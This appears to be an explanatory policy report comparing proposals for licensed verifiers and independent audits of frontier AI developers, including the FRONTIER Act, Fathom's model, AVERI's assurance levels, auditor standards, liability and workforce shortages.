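### Fathom's licensed verifiers

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and require companies to buy oversight from private regulators it licensed. These regulators would compete to find better or cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by someone at Fathom, dates the model to a decade ago, well before Fathom existed.

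Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which government sets the outcomes for AI systems. Licensed private bodies, which Fathom calls independent verification organisations, develop the technical tests and check whether the systems of participating companies meet those outcomes. Fathom says it accepts no corporate donations, but the verifiers would need customers, and in a competitive market those would presumably be the companies they assess.

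A company that passed verification would get a seal of approval and some legal protection. On a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Fathom's Shana Mansbach proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that a verified company had met a heightened standard of care. A court would assume that the company had been careful unless an injured person proved otherwise. Mansbach also expected verification to help companies get insurance and win cautious customers, such as school superintendents.

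State legislatures have taken up the idea in different forms. California's SB 813 would create an AI Standards and Safety Commission, and an early version offered certified developers protection in injury lawsuits. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* records that the state Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 in January 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. Virginia chose to study the model first, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* told a legislative commission to report by November 1 on verification and, if it recommended a framework, on whether the state could license verifiers. According to Fathom, Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in which verifiers check products against standards that the state sets.

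The Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would give verifiers much more power by having each applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets. The state could presumably reject an application, but two approved verifiers might still accept different levels of the same danger. That would leave a decision about public safety largely to private organisations, although Fathom's own model assigns that decision to government.

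### The federal version

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, defined as companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Smaller developers that met lower thresholds would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own published safety framework.

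A prospective verifier would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. An under secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or the models it verified proved inadequately controlled. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

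Each large developer would choose a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not quietly ask for changes to the final version. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The public would get a redacted report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

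Congress would set the required outcome, but very loosely. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion a year and the harm from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. On a simple reading of the bill, the model would be acceptable with any chance of catastrophe below 5% a year. Many people would find that intolerable, and another verifier could reach a very different limit by valuing the benefits differently. Congress would find it harder to agree on a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, but verifiers could not change that maximum by adjusting their estimates of the benefits.

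The bill gives developers no protection from lawsuits, but it would benefit them by barring states from imposing new duties on them concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. That could displace much of SB 53.

### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) comes closest to the system tested in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and decide which firm audited which company, so auditors would no longer have to please the companies they audit to get more work. The clearinghouse could presumably also withdraw a firm's accreditation.

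The proposal's four main recommendations include minimum standards for auditors but do not specify who decides how safe a model must be or who writes the tests. Joining is voluntary, and none of the four gives participating companies a legal benefit. Unlike Gujarat's factories, which could not opt out of an audit, a developer expecting a bad result could decline to pay the fee. A government could fix this by requiring participation or by buying only from companies that take part.

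The Federation prefers private auditors under government oversight partly because of two Supreme Court rulings. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation expects both to weaken neutral technical oversight by government. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure, especially when it assigned an auditor to a company the president favoured. Assigning auditors by a public lottery among qualified firms would make it harder for officials to interfere.

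Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes paying verifiers through a private fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. This would keep audited companies from paying their verifiers directly, and having a nonprofit run the fund might reduce the competition-law problems that arise when rival companies pool their money. Without a law, though, the fund would again depend on companies' willingness to contribute.

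### AVERI's assurance levels

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) quotes AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, calling it a think tank. AVERI does not plan to become a large auditing firm. It had raised $7.5 million by January from funders including Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if insurers began to require audits.

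AVERI's four levels describe how much an auditor examines and therefore how far to trust the conclusion. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
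| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, incident records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models and any relevant decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that disables the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Computing hardware too, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

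*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level for advanced AI generally and, in the near term, the second for the leading companies. When it was published in January, it considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Cost is not the main obstacle for large developers. For a company spending $10 billion over three years, an audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.15% of the budget.

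A high audit level does not mean that a model is safe. A second-level audit could find a model dangerous even if a first-level audit had found nothing wrong with it. Customers would have to check both the level and the conclusion, but a company could easily advertise only the level.

AVERI does not set a safety threshold. Auditors would choose their own tests and judge a company against the law, industry practice and the company's stated policies. Where the law is vague, the company's own threshold could therefore decide the result. A new nonprofit with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. AVERI models this nonprofit on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

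Companies would get no general immunity from lawsuits, though an audit might help them win government contracts or get insurance. They could pay for audits at the lower levels, but audits at the third level would need another source of funding. AVERI wanted progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of 2026.

### What auditors need to see

The conclusions an auditor can support depend on its access to a company's models, records and staff. An auditor that can only send questions to a finished model may find that the model refuses dangerous requests. To learn what would happen if the refusals failed, the auditor needs a version without safeguards. To check whether the company followed its own release rules, it needs internal records and interviews with the people who decided to release the model. An auditor looking for a model that the company has not disclosed would need records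 of how the company used its computers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also asks that auditors get enough time, computing power and technical help to run the tests properly. Companies should not keep an auditor's test questions or train on them without permission. They can protect their secrets by having auditors work on their premises or on monitored laptops. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would require them to report any important limits on what they saw.

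METR's outside review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents found gaps in 2026, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring.

### Standards for the audit itself

A standard for an AI system might allow the dosage chatbot to give dangerous answers at most 1% of the time, while a standard for auditing it would determine who chooses the 299 questions, whether the company may see them in advance and whether the auditor must report earlier failed attempts.

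Few auditing standards exist for AI. ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems, not of models. Laboratories can seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for competent testing not written for language models. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs a licensing programme for people who assess the ethics of AI products. The annual fee is $999, with the first year free for existing assessors.

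AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, comes closest to what auditors of advanced models need. METR, AVERI, RAND and several other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. The standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and bars payment that depends on the result. It also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. These rules make an evaluation easier to trust, but evaluators wrote them for themselves, and no regulator checks that anyone follows them.

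The tests are also less mature than those that financial auditors or pollution inspectors use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. An accreditation scheme should therefore test whether auditors can recognise a bad measurement, as well as whether they follow the correct procedure. For instance, it could give several applicants the same model with a hidden fault and see who finds it.

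### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Critics of the market model fear that companies will choose the most lenient verifier. Fathom replies that verifiers would compete under a common public standard and lose their licences if they did poor work. According to Fathom, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Outcomes are a good way to judge how well a verifier prevents common harms, such as bad medical advice, because a lenient verifier would soon accumulate failures. They work badly for rare catastrophes. If three models each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be an 86% chance of no catastrophe in five years. Their verifier would then look excellent, even if a stricter one could have made the models ten times safer.

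The licensing agency would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, much as Gujarat's inspectors repeated pollution readings. But the bill doesn't require these checks, and it lets developers pick their own verifiers. It would be much stronger if it required repeat tests on a random sample of assessments and had the department assign the verifiers.

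### Who could still sue?

Under Fathom's proposal, courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, even if the verifier's tests were weak. An injured customer could rebut the presumption with good evidence, but the company would often hold that evidence. NTIA's *Liability rules and standards*, part of an earlier US government report, recorded doubts about protecting AI companies from liability in this way. A legislature that grants the presumption should at least give the customer access to the full audit report.

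The FRONTIER Act would limit the liability of licensed verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over a death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, not just carelessness. By contrast, NTIA's *Independent evaluations* notes that financial auditors can be liable for false assurance.

AVERI argues for some protection from liability because auditors have little money compared with the developers they assess, and might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if one mistake could bankrupt them. This concern is reasonable, but AVERI wants any protection to depend on following good practice and wants either the auditor or the developer to always be liable. The FRONTIER Act would still let victims sue the developer, but a cap on damages for careless verifiers would remove the risk of bankruptcy without removing nearly all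 of their legal incentive to be careful.

### Are there enough qualified people?

Probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI in January, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If each audit needed 15 full-time specialists, auditing the Accord's six signatories would take 90. Auditing 30 companies would take 450, possibly more than the whole field employed.

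Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. Rules in other fields often bar auditors from earning more than 10% or 15% of their fees from a single client. A firm that audited only the six signatories and earned the same from each would exceed both limits, with about 17% of its fees coming from each client.

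Proponents reply that the supply can grow. AVERI suggests training academics, letting specialists work as subcontractors, and combining small evaluators with large accounting or security firms. People who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no stake in the company. AVERI expects the field could already cover most developers at the lower levels. The FRONTIER Act also allows for the shortage, because its verification duty would start at least a year after the department licensed a verifier able to take on a client.

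These measures would help, but if a government demanded thorough audits of every developer immediately, most of the audits would be poor. It would do better to start with the few largest developers and add others as more auditors qualify. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach and would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report each year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.
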